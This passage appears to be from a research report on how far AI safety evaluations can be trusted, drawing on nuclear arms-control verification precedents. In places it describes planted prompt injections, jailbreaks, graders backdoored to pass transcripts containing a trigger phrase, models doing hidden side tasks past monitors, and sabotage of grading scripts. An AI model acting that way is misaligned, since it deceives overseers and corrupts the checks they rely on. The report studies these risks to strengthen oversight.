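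In a test on software repairs, a model reviewing code in a new conversation rated a working repair above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own repair in the next turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. This bias toward its own work mostly raised the ratings of bad repairs. In another test, the same bias made models five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Letting the models reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

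The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker for actions by other models or people. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A developer who checks a reviewer on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss the bias and trust the reviewer too much once it is in use.

Having a separate grader read the finished transcript as new material takes little effort and avoids most of this bias. The bias remains a risk with shortcuts, such as asking the retrained coding assistant at the end of each session whether it had approval for everything it deleted.

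### Nine graders, two votes

If one grader might share the target's errors, a developer could use several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

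On the first collection, the average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. The correction used earlier for repeated runs from one seed also applies here, so nine votes are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. More graders of this kind could never raise that total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent graders would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such questions.

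The best single grader matched the panel on one collection and beat it on the other two, once by 84% to 78%, but identifying the best grader requires human labels. Weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing graders from different families helped little, since the correlation was 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

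Ambiguous questions may explain some of these shared errors, because the models may have chosen reasonable readings that most people didn't, but they can't explain all of them. The panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies. If errors are similarly correlated in safety grading, the three graders from different companies in Petri 2.0 are worth about 1.7 independent graders.

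Having people read every transcript that either grader flags is a better way to use a second grader in a safety audit than voting. Suppose each grader misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good transcripts. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same failure 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both miss about 10% of failures, which is still half as many as one grader misses alone. False alarms rise from 5% to about 8% of good transcripts. In an audit of 4,100 sessions, that adds about 120 transcripts, or 30 hours of reading at 15 minutes each.

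### Targets trained against their testers

Training can also fit a target model to its tester. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks from GPT-Red, so Sol's 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red is only weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker not used in its training.

The best available evidence on what a fresh attacker finds comes from earlier models. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the company had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3. The finished GPT-Red still broke nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5, so training against one generation of attackers left the models open to the next. But GPT-Red was stronger than its precursors as well as new, and a fresh attacker only as strong as the precursors might have found less. Sol may also hold up better than its predecessors because it trained against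 a much better attacker.

Training against a grader has a similar effect. Suppose the target fails on 10% of items and the grader catches three-quarters of those failures. If the developer trains away 90% of the failures that the grader catches and none of those it misses, the true failure rate falls from 10% to 3.25%. But the failure rate measured by the grader falls from 7.5% to 0.75%, so progress looks much greater than it is, and the grader now misses about three-quarters of the remaining failures. In practice, the training would probably remove some of the missed failures too.

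Developers can reduce the problem by keeping tests out of training. In its report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, Anthropic accepts that tests predict behaviour in new situations less well when they closely resemble the training. It therefore used none of the test scenarios in training, generated many of the prompts afresh for every run, and left out training examples of the most serious kinds of sabotage that it tests for. Fresh prompts are harder to memorise, but the same auditor still generates them, so its assumptions about what might go wrong still shape the tests. METR, which reviewed the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and thought some unwanted behaviours might have gone undetected.

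Even when the tests are kept separate, testers and targets from one company share much of their training. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. When an older Claude model audits or grades a newer one, the newer model may therefore have learned from the older one's transcripts and picked up any bad habits in them.

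A tester can still find faults in a model that shares its origin. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, and it could break GPT-5.5. In another experiment, Anthropic trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, using realistic variants of its normal training, and its automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparable normal models. But the extra training had created those faults, and the comparison would not reveal a fault that the normal models also had.

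### Models that help to build their own tests

While preparing Opus 4.6 for release, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the software testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its own abilities were measured. It didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it judged that its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals.

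The absence of evidence that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal is a partly circular reason to trust it, because the model had helped repair the software that some of the tests ran on. But Anthropic also saw the model make occasional careless errors in everyday use inside the company, such as deleting files by accident, which suggested that it was not reliable enough to hide a goal across many tests. In a separate test, Anthropic told the model to complete a hidden side task without attracting attention, and it succeeded only 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That is reasonable for sabotage that has to succeed repeatedly, but one unnoticed change to a grading script could affect every later result.

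Unintentional errors are probably a more common problem. If a model is wrong about what counts as approval, it may write a check that contains the same error and then pass it. Anthropic warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

A developer can test a repaired pipeline by running it on the old snapshot, whose results are already known, and on a model with a planted fault. If the pipeline no longer finds the fault, the repair has probably broken something. Having a different model do the repairs also helps, though judging by Kohli's and Kim's measurements, that model may well make some of the same mistakes.

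### Tests from another company

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

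OpenAI (2025) said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. The outside tests seem to have confirmed known faults more than they uncovered new ones. But they also covered subjects that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and this may be the main benefit of using another company's tests.

The exercise also showed that an outside grader makes its own errors. On one jailbreak test, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI staff read the transcripts and concluded that the grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. It often marked a tactful redirection as a failure, and did so more often with the Claude models. In one test, a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against certain tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4, which had recommended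 lawful criteria such as credit history and references.

Attacks developed against one model can also miss the weaknesses of another. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had developed to attack particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI had expected, but they may have had weaknesses that those conversations did not test. In another test, the Claude models resisted some attacks in less common languages, apparently because they did not understand them. An update that improved a model's grasp of those languages could remove this protection, so a developer should repeat such attacks even if the old snapshot resisted them.

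OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, so a rerun could probably include an exchange. However, both companies tested models that were already public. To use this method before release, a developer would have to give a competitor early access to the update.

### Held-out attackers and human samples

A developer can get some of the same benefit in-house by holding out an attacker, which means never using its attacks for training. But a successful attack is also good training material. Once the developer uses it to fix the model, the attacker is no longer held out, and the next update needs a new one. Building another GPT-Red for each update would be very expensive, so it might be more practical to reserve some scenarios and a cheaper attacker for the final check. The developer would first have to verify that this attacker, too, can break comparable models.

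The most direct remedy is the random sample of grader-passed transcripts already included in the labelling budget above, because it also shows how strongly the grader's errors overlap with the target's. With error rates of 10% and 5%, a sample of 300 passed transcripts should contain about two missed failures if the errors are independent and about eight if their correlation is 0.3. When failures are much rarer, 300 labels will usually include too few failures to distinguish these two cases.

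People share errors too, though apparently fewer than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison somewhat favours people because it treats the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted.

Gorbett and colleagues tested a check that needs no human labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. If two models both accepted both claims, they must have shared an error. After allowing for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the data. A developer could use it by asking the target and the grader whether a deletion was authorised and, in a separate conversation, whether it was unauthorised. The method can't catch a shared error if both models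 answer the two questions consistently, for example if both always treat deleting old backups as needing no approval.

The researchers also tried to direct human readers to the items that two models were most likely to both get wrong. They ranked the claims that both models accepted by how uncertain the less certain probe was. In the most uncertain tenth, 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. An outside tester would need access to the models' internal activity to do this. The developer should also keep a random sample, because a sample of doubtful cases can't show how common shared errors are and will miss those that both models make with confidence.

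## Arms-control precedents for measuring equipment built by the inspected state

A company that looks for errors its grader shares with the target wants to find them, but a state under inspection may prefer to leave them hidden, especially if it built the grader. Nuclear specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The two sides need a device that takes the measurement and reports only the agreed answer, and each has reason to distrust a device the other built.

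### Certification and authentication

The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be confident that the device will not leak secrets. Arms-control specialists call the process of gaining this confidence certification. The inspectors must be confident that the device's results are true, which they establish through authentication. According to *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, they need to confirm that the equipment matches its design, works as intended and has no hidden features that would let the host pass off the wrong material. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) also presented both ideas at a joint meeting of US and Chinese arms-control groups in Beijing.

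Either task is fairly easy alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that doing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Inspectors who have it last could add a hidden transmitter, and a host who has it last could add a switch that turns on the green light whatever the container holds. The inspectors can't take the device home to check it after the measurement, because by then it may contain secret data.

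Buying the device from a neutral supplier doesn't solve this. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last party to have sole control of it, even if it was bought off the shelf. By that rule, most pipelines for testing AI models are host-provided. Anyone can read Petri's code, but once a developer has installed it on its own servers, an inspector can't assume that the installed copy matches the published version.

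The usual compromise is an information barrier, a combination of shielding, simple software and procedures around the detector. Equipment inside the barrier compares the secret measurement with a threshold that is not secret, and inspectors see only a green or red light. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2002) describes the idea. The barrier protects the host well but hides most of what inspectors would normally use to judge whether an instrument is working. Inspectors of an AI model would be in the same position if transcripts were withheld because they contained dangerous instructions or trade secrets, and the inspectors saw only "pass" or "fail".

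### The Russian-built plutonium detector

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could verify plutonium and other material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Work on the instruments began in December 1997. The experts settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*).

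American laboratories built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, then built a device called AVNG under a contract with US laboratories. The Initiative ended in 2002, but the laboratories continued the work. *Progress of the AVNG System* reports that the device was nearly complete by 2005. It was not demonstrated until June 2009, more than 11 years after the technical work began, and nobody has used it under a treaty.

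The Americans already knew the device well when they saw it work, because both sides had drawn up the specifications and reviewed the design at many joint meetings. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) also describes a feature that let observers check the device. In open mode, used for material that was not secret, an external screen showed the full measurements. In secure mode, only the lights worked. One computer controlled the mode and a second did the measuring, and no information could pass from the first to the second. The measuring computer therefore received no signal indicating whether the object was a test object or a secret one, and it performed the same operations on both.

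The US observers were not allowed into the room, so they sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed events by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording.

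The test objects were four plutonium sources of 1 to 3.5 kg. Russian institutes had made and certified them. A Russian laboratory measured them again in separate acceptance tests and sent the data to the United States, where experts confirmed that the results agreed with the certificates. The tests also used a decoy, the "imitator", which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. At one point the observers chose which source came next. On the last day, the operators measured a source in open mode, filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified, and measured it again in secure mode.

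Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that AVNG displayed the correct lights every time and shut down as designed when the operators opened a door during a secure measurement. But they don't describe measuring the fourth source, whose mass of 2 kg and ratio of 0.10 were right on the two thresholds, where errors would have been most likely.

Secrecy had already made the American prototypes hard to troubleshoot. They developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where no diagnostic information was available, and Langner and colleagues report that the teams spent a lot of time looking for the causes. An AI inspector with only a pass or fail result would have the same trouble telling a faulty grader from a faulty model.

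### One design built in two countries

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the partners had to develop their device without discussing anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The device, an information barrier, reads gamma rays from a sealed container and turns on a green or red light. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) reports that each country built its own prototype from the same design. The device consists of cheap commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, they could still examine every module except the one that processes the data.

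Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt, but the host supplied the equipment and the inspectors did not authenticate it during the exercise. The partners tested the device on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested the improved version in 2014. They also wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

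Norway and the United Kingdom are friendly governments, but after eight years of joint work their report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described the device as a research tool. It had not been used under a treaty, and the partners called authenticating equipment and keeping it secure afterwards elaborate and time-consuming. Allies can also disagree about what needs checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that in a US–UK exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspectors had not expected to justify their authentication tasks to the host, and friction followed.

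### Each side brings its own instruments

Rivals reached agreement faster when neither had to rely on the other's equipment. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to measure their size held up ratification for years. The United States preferred CORRTEX, which estimates the size of a blast from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby shaft. The Soviet Union preferred to measure tremors from far away. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the cable had to be within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb, and Soviet officials had objected that this might allow spying.

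In December 1987 the two governments agreed to settle the question by experiment. They carried out one test in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. Both teams brought their own equipment to both tests, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, and shared the data from both methods. On the day of the second test, the US government said in a statement, now in the Reagan Library, that CORRTEX had proved effective and nonintrusive.

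The treaty entered into force in December 1990, three years after the two countries agreed to the experiment. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so US teams never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the treaty. Still, the experiment achieved its purpose of getting two rivals to accept a way of checking each other.

The best example of equipment in regular treaty use is a simple neutron detector. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, designed it in the late 1980s for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors later used it under START and New START, the treaties on long-range weapons, according to Sandia Lab News. Under these later treaties, inspectors used it to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear really were. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's rules for START required the inspecting side to hand over one of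 nearly every type of radiation equipment it used, for the host to buy or examine before the first inspection with that equipment.

This arrangement was much easier than AVNG's because the objects were supposed to contain no nuclear material, so a neutron reading revealed no warhead secrets. The same distinction applies to AI models. A state could probably show inspectors whole transcripts of a coding assistant deleting files in invented scenarios. It probably could not show them transcripts of a model giving working instructions for a biological weapon, so only that kind of test needs an information barrier.

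### Choosing at random among identical units

When the host must keep the device after certifying it, random selection lets the inspectors examine others like it. The host presents several identical units. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home, where they can dismantle them without time pressure. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues combined this with joint design, certification of all the units by the host, and a joint test of the chosen unit shortly before use.

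The gain depends on the number of units. With two units, one for use and one for examination, a host that tampers with one has an even chance of success. With ten units, of which the inspectors use one and examine three, the host's best plan is to tamper with two. The plan works only if the inspectors use one of these and take home three clean units, which happens about 13% of the time. They find a tampered unit 53% of the time. (This assumes that examination always reveals tampering.)

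MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) stress in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that random selection moves the problem more than it solves it. Somebody still has to examine the units that inspectors take home. The inspectors also have to be sure that nobody alters the unit chosen for measurement before it is used, which is hard when it sits in a foreign weapons laboratory. Random selection also can't reveal a design flaw that every unit shares.

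### From warheads to pipelines

Each technique has a counterpart in AI testing.

| Technique | Nuclear equipment | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides agree on specifications | Both sides write the seeds, scoring criteria and software |
| Simple hardware and open plans | Inspectors check each module against the drawings | Inspectors read the code and check its hash before each run |
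| Calibration on known objects | Certified plutonium and a decoy | Models with planted faults and models without them |
| Random selection | One unit for use, others for examination | Random choice of servers, seeds and transcripts |
| Separate instruments | Both sides measure the same explosion | Both sides test the same snapshot |

The arms-control precedents apply best to the ordinary code in the pipeline. Brotz distinguishes two ways of checking such code. In a functional comparison, inspectors establish that the software does everything in the agreed requirements and nothing else. In an exact comparison, they check that it matches a trusted copy bit for bit. A functional comparison is slow and leaves some doubt, but inspectors need to do it only once for each version of the software that connects the pipeline's parts. Before every later run, they can just check the software's hash, provided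 that they trust the hardware that computes it.

Inspectors can check a neural grader only by the exact comparison. The hash of its weights shows that the file hasn't changed, but nobody can read billions of numbers and confirm that they do what the requirements describe and nothing more. MacArthur and colleagues' 2012 design rules forbid either side to include a "black box", any element that the other side doesn't fully understand, and every current grader would break this rule. The danger is greater than with AVNG because the host also trains the target. The host could in principle train the grader to pass any transcript containing a certain phrase and train the target to use that phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues' result on hidden triggers means that inspectors can't count on finding this by testing the grader.

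The 1988 experiment suggests that the two sides could get round this by each grading the same transcripts with its own model. A rigged grader on the host's side would then disagree with the inspectors' grader, and people from both countries could read the disputed cases. If the transcripts are secret, the inspectors' grader has to run inside the host's barrier, and the host has to limit what that grader can send out. One yes or no for each of 4,100 transcripts could leak at most 4,100 bits, or about 500 bytes, which is enough for a password but far too little for a model's weights.

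If each side ran its own complete pipeline, the results would be more independent but harder to interpret. Both methods in 1988 measured the size of one explosion. Singapore's and South Korea's pipelines, by contrast, gave the same agent quite different scores on the same tasks, though neither country was trying to mislead. Two rivals would need to explain such a difference before treating a disagreement as evidence of cheating.

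Models with planted faults can serve much the same purpose as the certified plutonium. The pipeline should flag them and pass harmless models, including one that, like the imitator, behaves oddly without being dangerous. But another laboratory can reweigh a plutonium source, whereas human reviewers often disagree about whether a transcript shows a failure. The two governments could keep only the examples on which their reviewers agree, but the set would then lack borderline cases, as the demonstration in Sarov seems to have done.

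Calibration also works only if the tool treats test objects like real ones. A pipeline can imitate AVNG's separate computers by removing labels that show the grader which model wrote a transcript, but the writing style may still reveal it. AVNG had a similar weakness, since its reference plutonium could differ from the plutonium in a warhead. Inspectors could check AVNG's short program for instructions that treated the two differently, but they can't check a grader this way.

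Planting faults in the tools themselves may be the best way to find out how much this matters. Brotz proposes testing methods of functional comparison on deliberately modified designs, where one organisation makes the changes and another tries to detect them blind, and suggests this as a model for international work. For an evaluation pipeline, one country's researchers could sabotage some copies of a grader, and the other country's could try to tell which ones. Neither country would have to reveal a frontier model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also discusses verification research that both countries could trust.

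Random selection among copies of a grader is nearly useless, because a hash shows that they are identical and a planted trigger would be in all of them. Random selection is more useful for choosing which servers run the test and which transcripts people read. Inspectors should also draw the seeds at random, and only after the host has fixed the snapshot, so that the host can't train the model on them. A few new seeds supplied on the day would serve the same purpose as the baggage tag. If the logs contain plausible responses to them, the host can't have prepared the whole record in advance, though this doesn't prove that the tested model is the one in use.

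START required inspectors to hand their tools to the host, but doing the same with AI is riskier. A host that studies a neutron detector may look for ways to shield a source, while a developer that studies an automated attacker can train its model against it directly. The inspectors could hand over the software early and withhold the attacks and seeds until the test, but they would need new ones after each run on the host's servers.

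Frequent revision is probably the greatest practical difficulty. AVNG's designers spent more than a decade on one device, whereas Petri has had three major versions since October 2025. If authenticating a new grader took both countries' teams ten working days, four revisions a year would take 40 days. Changing the grader with each of 30 model updates would take 300 days, which is more than the working days in a year. Separate modules help because the teams can check the unchanged ones by hash, but new grader weights would need a full set of tests.

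The two sides could freeze an authenticated grader for a year and use it on every update. It would gradually fall behind the models it tests, as happened when Anthropic's older models failed to find loopholes in the company's training environments. The host could also run its newest tools without authentication. If those tools found a failure, the inspectors could check the transcript and would have little reason to suspect the host of inventing it, though they would have much less reason to believe a report that the model had passed.

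All of these techniques depend on some goodwill. In their 2012 procedure, MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to work. They also expect reciprocity to restrain the host, which will be the inspector on the next visit. That incentive would be weaker if only one of the two states had a model near the agreed limit.

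## Statements, joint tests and proposals: would rival states accept the results?

The United States and China are the states most likely to have models near such a limit, and in 2026 their governments began talking about AI risks. They have not agreed to inspect each other's models, and there is no public record of either accepting an automated safety result from the other. The best available evidence on whether they would accept one comes from their talks, from tests of each other's models, and from what researchers in both countries say a convincing result would need.

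### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, American and Chinese trade negotiators added AI to their agenda. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

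Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House then announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting was due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two days before the presidents met again, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

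In a speech in New York on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 seems to have produced little on this point. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on testing. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What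 should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments may have talked about this in private, but they have announced nothing.

Trump and Xi also differ in their public positions. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

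Exchanging best practices could be a useful start, though it would not oblige either government to share its test results or believe the other's. Both governments could run the same public test on the same open-weight model in their own laboratories and then compare scores. Any difference would come from their methods, and neither side would reveal anything about its own frontier models. The international network of AI institutes began its joint tests in much this way.

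### Testing a rival's model without its help

The network's founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The joint tests therefore show that friendly governments can compare methods, and that even they get different scores from different pipelines. The tests provide little evidence about whether a government would believe a rival.

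In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, published the closest thing so far to a cross-border inspection, an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI did not need the other side's permission because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers. Agents built on the most secure of the three were about 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

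CAISI ran its own tests on known weights, which avoids most of the problems that arise when the inspected side supplies the equipment. DeepSeek or a Chinese government laboratory could load the same weights and repeat the jailbreak. But the evaluation also scored how often the models echoed what CAISI considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Beijing is unlikely to accept CAISI's judgment of which narratives are misleading. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if every number was right, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the tests served a commercial purpose.

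Chinese organisations test American models too. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a risk-monitoring platform in November 2025. It runs benchmarks on Chinese, American and European models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. An outside tester can only question closed American models through the company's public interface. The tester can't check the hash of the weights, so it can't prove which snapshot of the model produced the answers, and the company's filters may change the results.

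The US government can examine any Chinese model whose weights are public, and keep a copy to compare with the next version. China can't do the same with Claude or GPT models unless Anthropic or OpenAI cooperates. The US government may therefore see little reason to negotiate for access it already has. It would have more reason if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models.

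### Why Beijing would distrust American tools

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the distrust on both sides in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Dong argues that from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system based on US companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests. Washington would get little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders can't verify.

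Dong's main example is Mythos, which Anthropic first offered only to selected institutions in April 2026. Dong says that whoever classified it as a potentially catastrophic risk relied mostly on American standards for an American product. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had assessed the model alone or with other institutions. Dong adds that access depended more on geopolitical camps than on safety records, and that terms such as "safety case" have also become tools of industrial policy.

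Some of this is hard to test from outside. Even if a company restricts a model with strong hacking abilities for exactly the reasons it gives, its list of trusted institutions would probably still come mainly from its own country and its allies. A rival government can reject a result simply because it thinks the company could have influenced it, without having to prove bad faith.

A company has several ways to help its model pass without falsifying a score. It can train the model against the tool that will test it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-Red. It can choose criteria on which its models do well. It could also train a grader to be lenient whenever a transcript contains a hidden cue. Only the last is clearly cheating, so a rival may have good grounds to discount a pass even from a company that has done nothing dishonest.

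Secrecy makes these doubts harder to resolve. A strong automated attacker could also be used to do harm, because the attacks it writes would work on products that people use. OpenAI therefore keeps GPT-Red inside the company, and outsiders can't repeat its tests. If OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke a model, it can share the successful attack for others to try, but it has no comparable evidence to share when GPT-Red finds nothing. It could release a log of all the failed attempts, but the log wouldn't show whether GPT-Red had attacked as well as it could.

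Letting a rival use the attacker remotely would solve only part of the problem. If a Chinese developer asked OpenAI to run GPT-Red on the developer's newest model, both companies would learn the model's weaknesses. The developer would also have to trust that OpenAI had run the full-strength attacker and reported everything it found. A rival government would probably prefer to have its own attacker, even a weaker one.

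### Open code, private questions and two attackers

The simplest objection to a pipeline is that it might contain a hidden instruction. Publishing the code answers this, because both governments can have their experts read it and keep identical copies. But if the seeds are public too, the developer can train its model on them, so the test items have to stay private. The inspected side then has to trust that the inspectors did not invent an unfair test after seeing how the model behaved.

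Both sides can guard against this by committing to their choices in the right order. The host first publishes a hash of the snapshot. The inspectors then write their seeds and scoring criteria in a file and publish its hash. After that, they reveal the file and start the test. If the host later swaps the model or the inspectors rewrite the criteria, the new hash will not match the published one.

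Each side can supply its own auditor as well as its own grader, because the choice of auditor can greatly change the result even when nobody cheats, as it did in the Bloom experiments. If an American and a Chinese auditor both test the model and both graders read every transcript, the two sides can at least see how much the result depends on the choice of auditor.

For the coding assistant's rerun, this would mean 16,400 sessions, with two auditors each running 4,100 on each of two snapshots. At one hour each and 200 at a time, the sessions would take 82 hours, or about three and a half days. If the two graders disagreed on 10% of the new snapshot's 8,200 sessions, and one person from each country spent 15 minutes reading each disputed transcript, the reading would take 410 hours, or eight and a half working days for six people. With set-up, repeats and writing up, the rerun would take about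 16 working days instead of eight.

That is still within the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. But the calculation assumes that nobody needs to read the cases where the graders agree, and two graders can agree on a wrong answer. It also leaves out translation and arguments over what counts as a failure. Thirty updates a year would require several teams. Two rivals might reserve the full procedure for large updates, if they could agree on which updates are large.

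### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Another response is to give the tool to an organisation that does not sell models. Anthropic did this when it handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs, so it no longer decides how the tool changes. Its control had been a weakness because one of its own models came top in Petri's first published comparison.

Other kinds of influence remain after the transfer. Much of Petri's original design and many of its standard seeds came from Anthropic. Anthropic's pre-release audit uses a separate, much larger collection of seeds that the company does not share. Most importantly, Petri is only the software that connects the models, so someone still has to choose one model as auditor and another as grader. If these are Claude or GPT models, Dong's objection to US companies' closed models applies as much as before.

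Whether Beijing regards Meridian Labs, Petri's custodian, as neutral matters little for the code, because the code is open. A Chinese laboratory can download Petri, read it, freeze a version and replace the American auditor and grader with Chinese models. If Meridian Labs later made a change that the laboratory disliked, the laboratory could keep using the old version.

A custodian matters more for material that cannot be made public, such as private seeds, successful attacks and transcripts with dangerous content. If the custodian were an American non-profit, a US court or government agency could order it to hand over files or stop working with a Chinese partner, and even honest staff might have no way to refuse. For the same reason, the US government would probably not accept a Chinese university as custodian.

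Both sides might accept an institution in a third country. Dong names Singapore and Europe among the places whose scientists should work on verification with Chinese and American scientists. Singapore's institute already has experience of joint testing, but in a network that includes the United States and not China. Alternatively, each government could write half of the private seeds and reveal them only on the day of the test, so that nobody would need to hold the whole collection of test items before then. The host could still train its model on its own half, so the inspectors would have to report results for their half separately.

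### Doubts about evaluators within one country

American companies and the evaluators who test their models share a legal system and a language, and often know one another personally. Even so, people in the field question the evaluators' independence, because evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill for access and may need their approval to publish, as METR did for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

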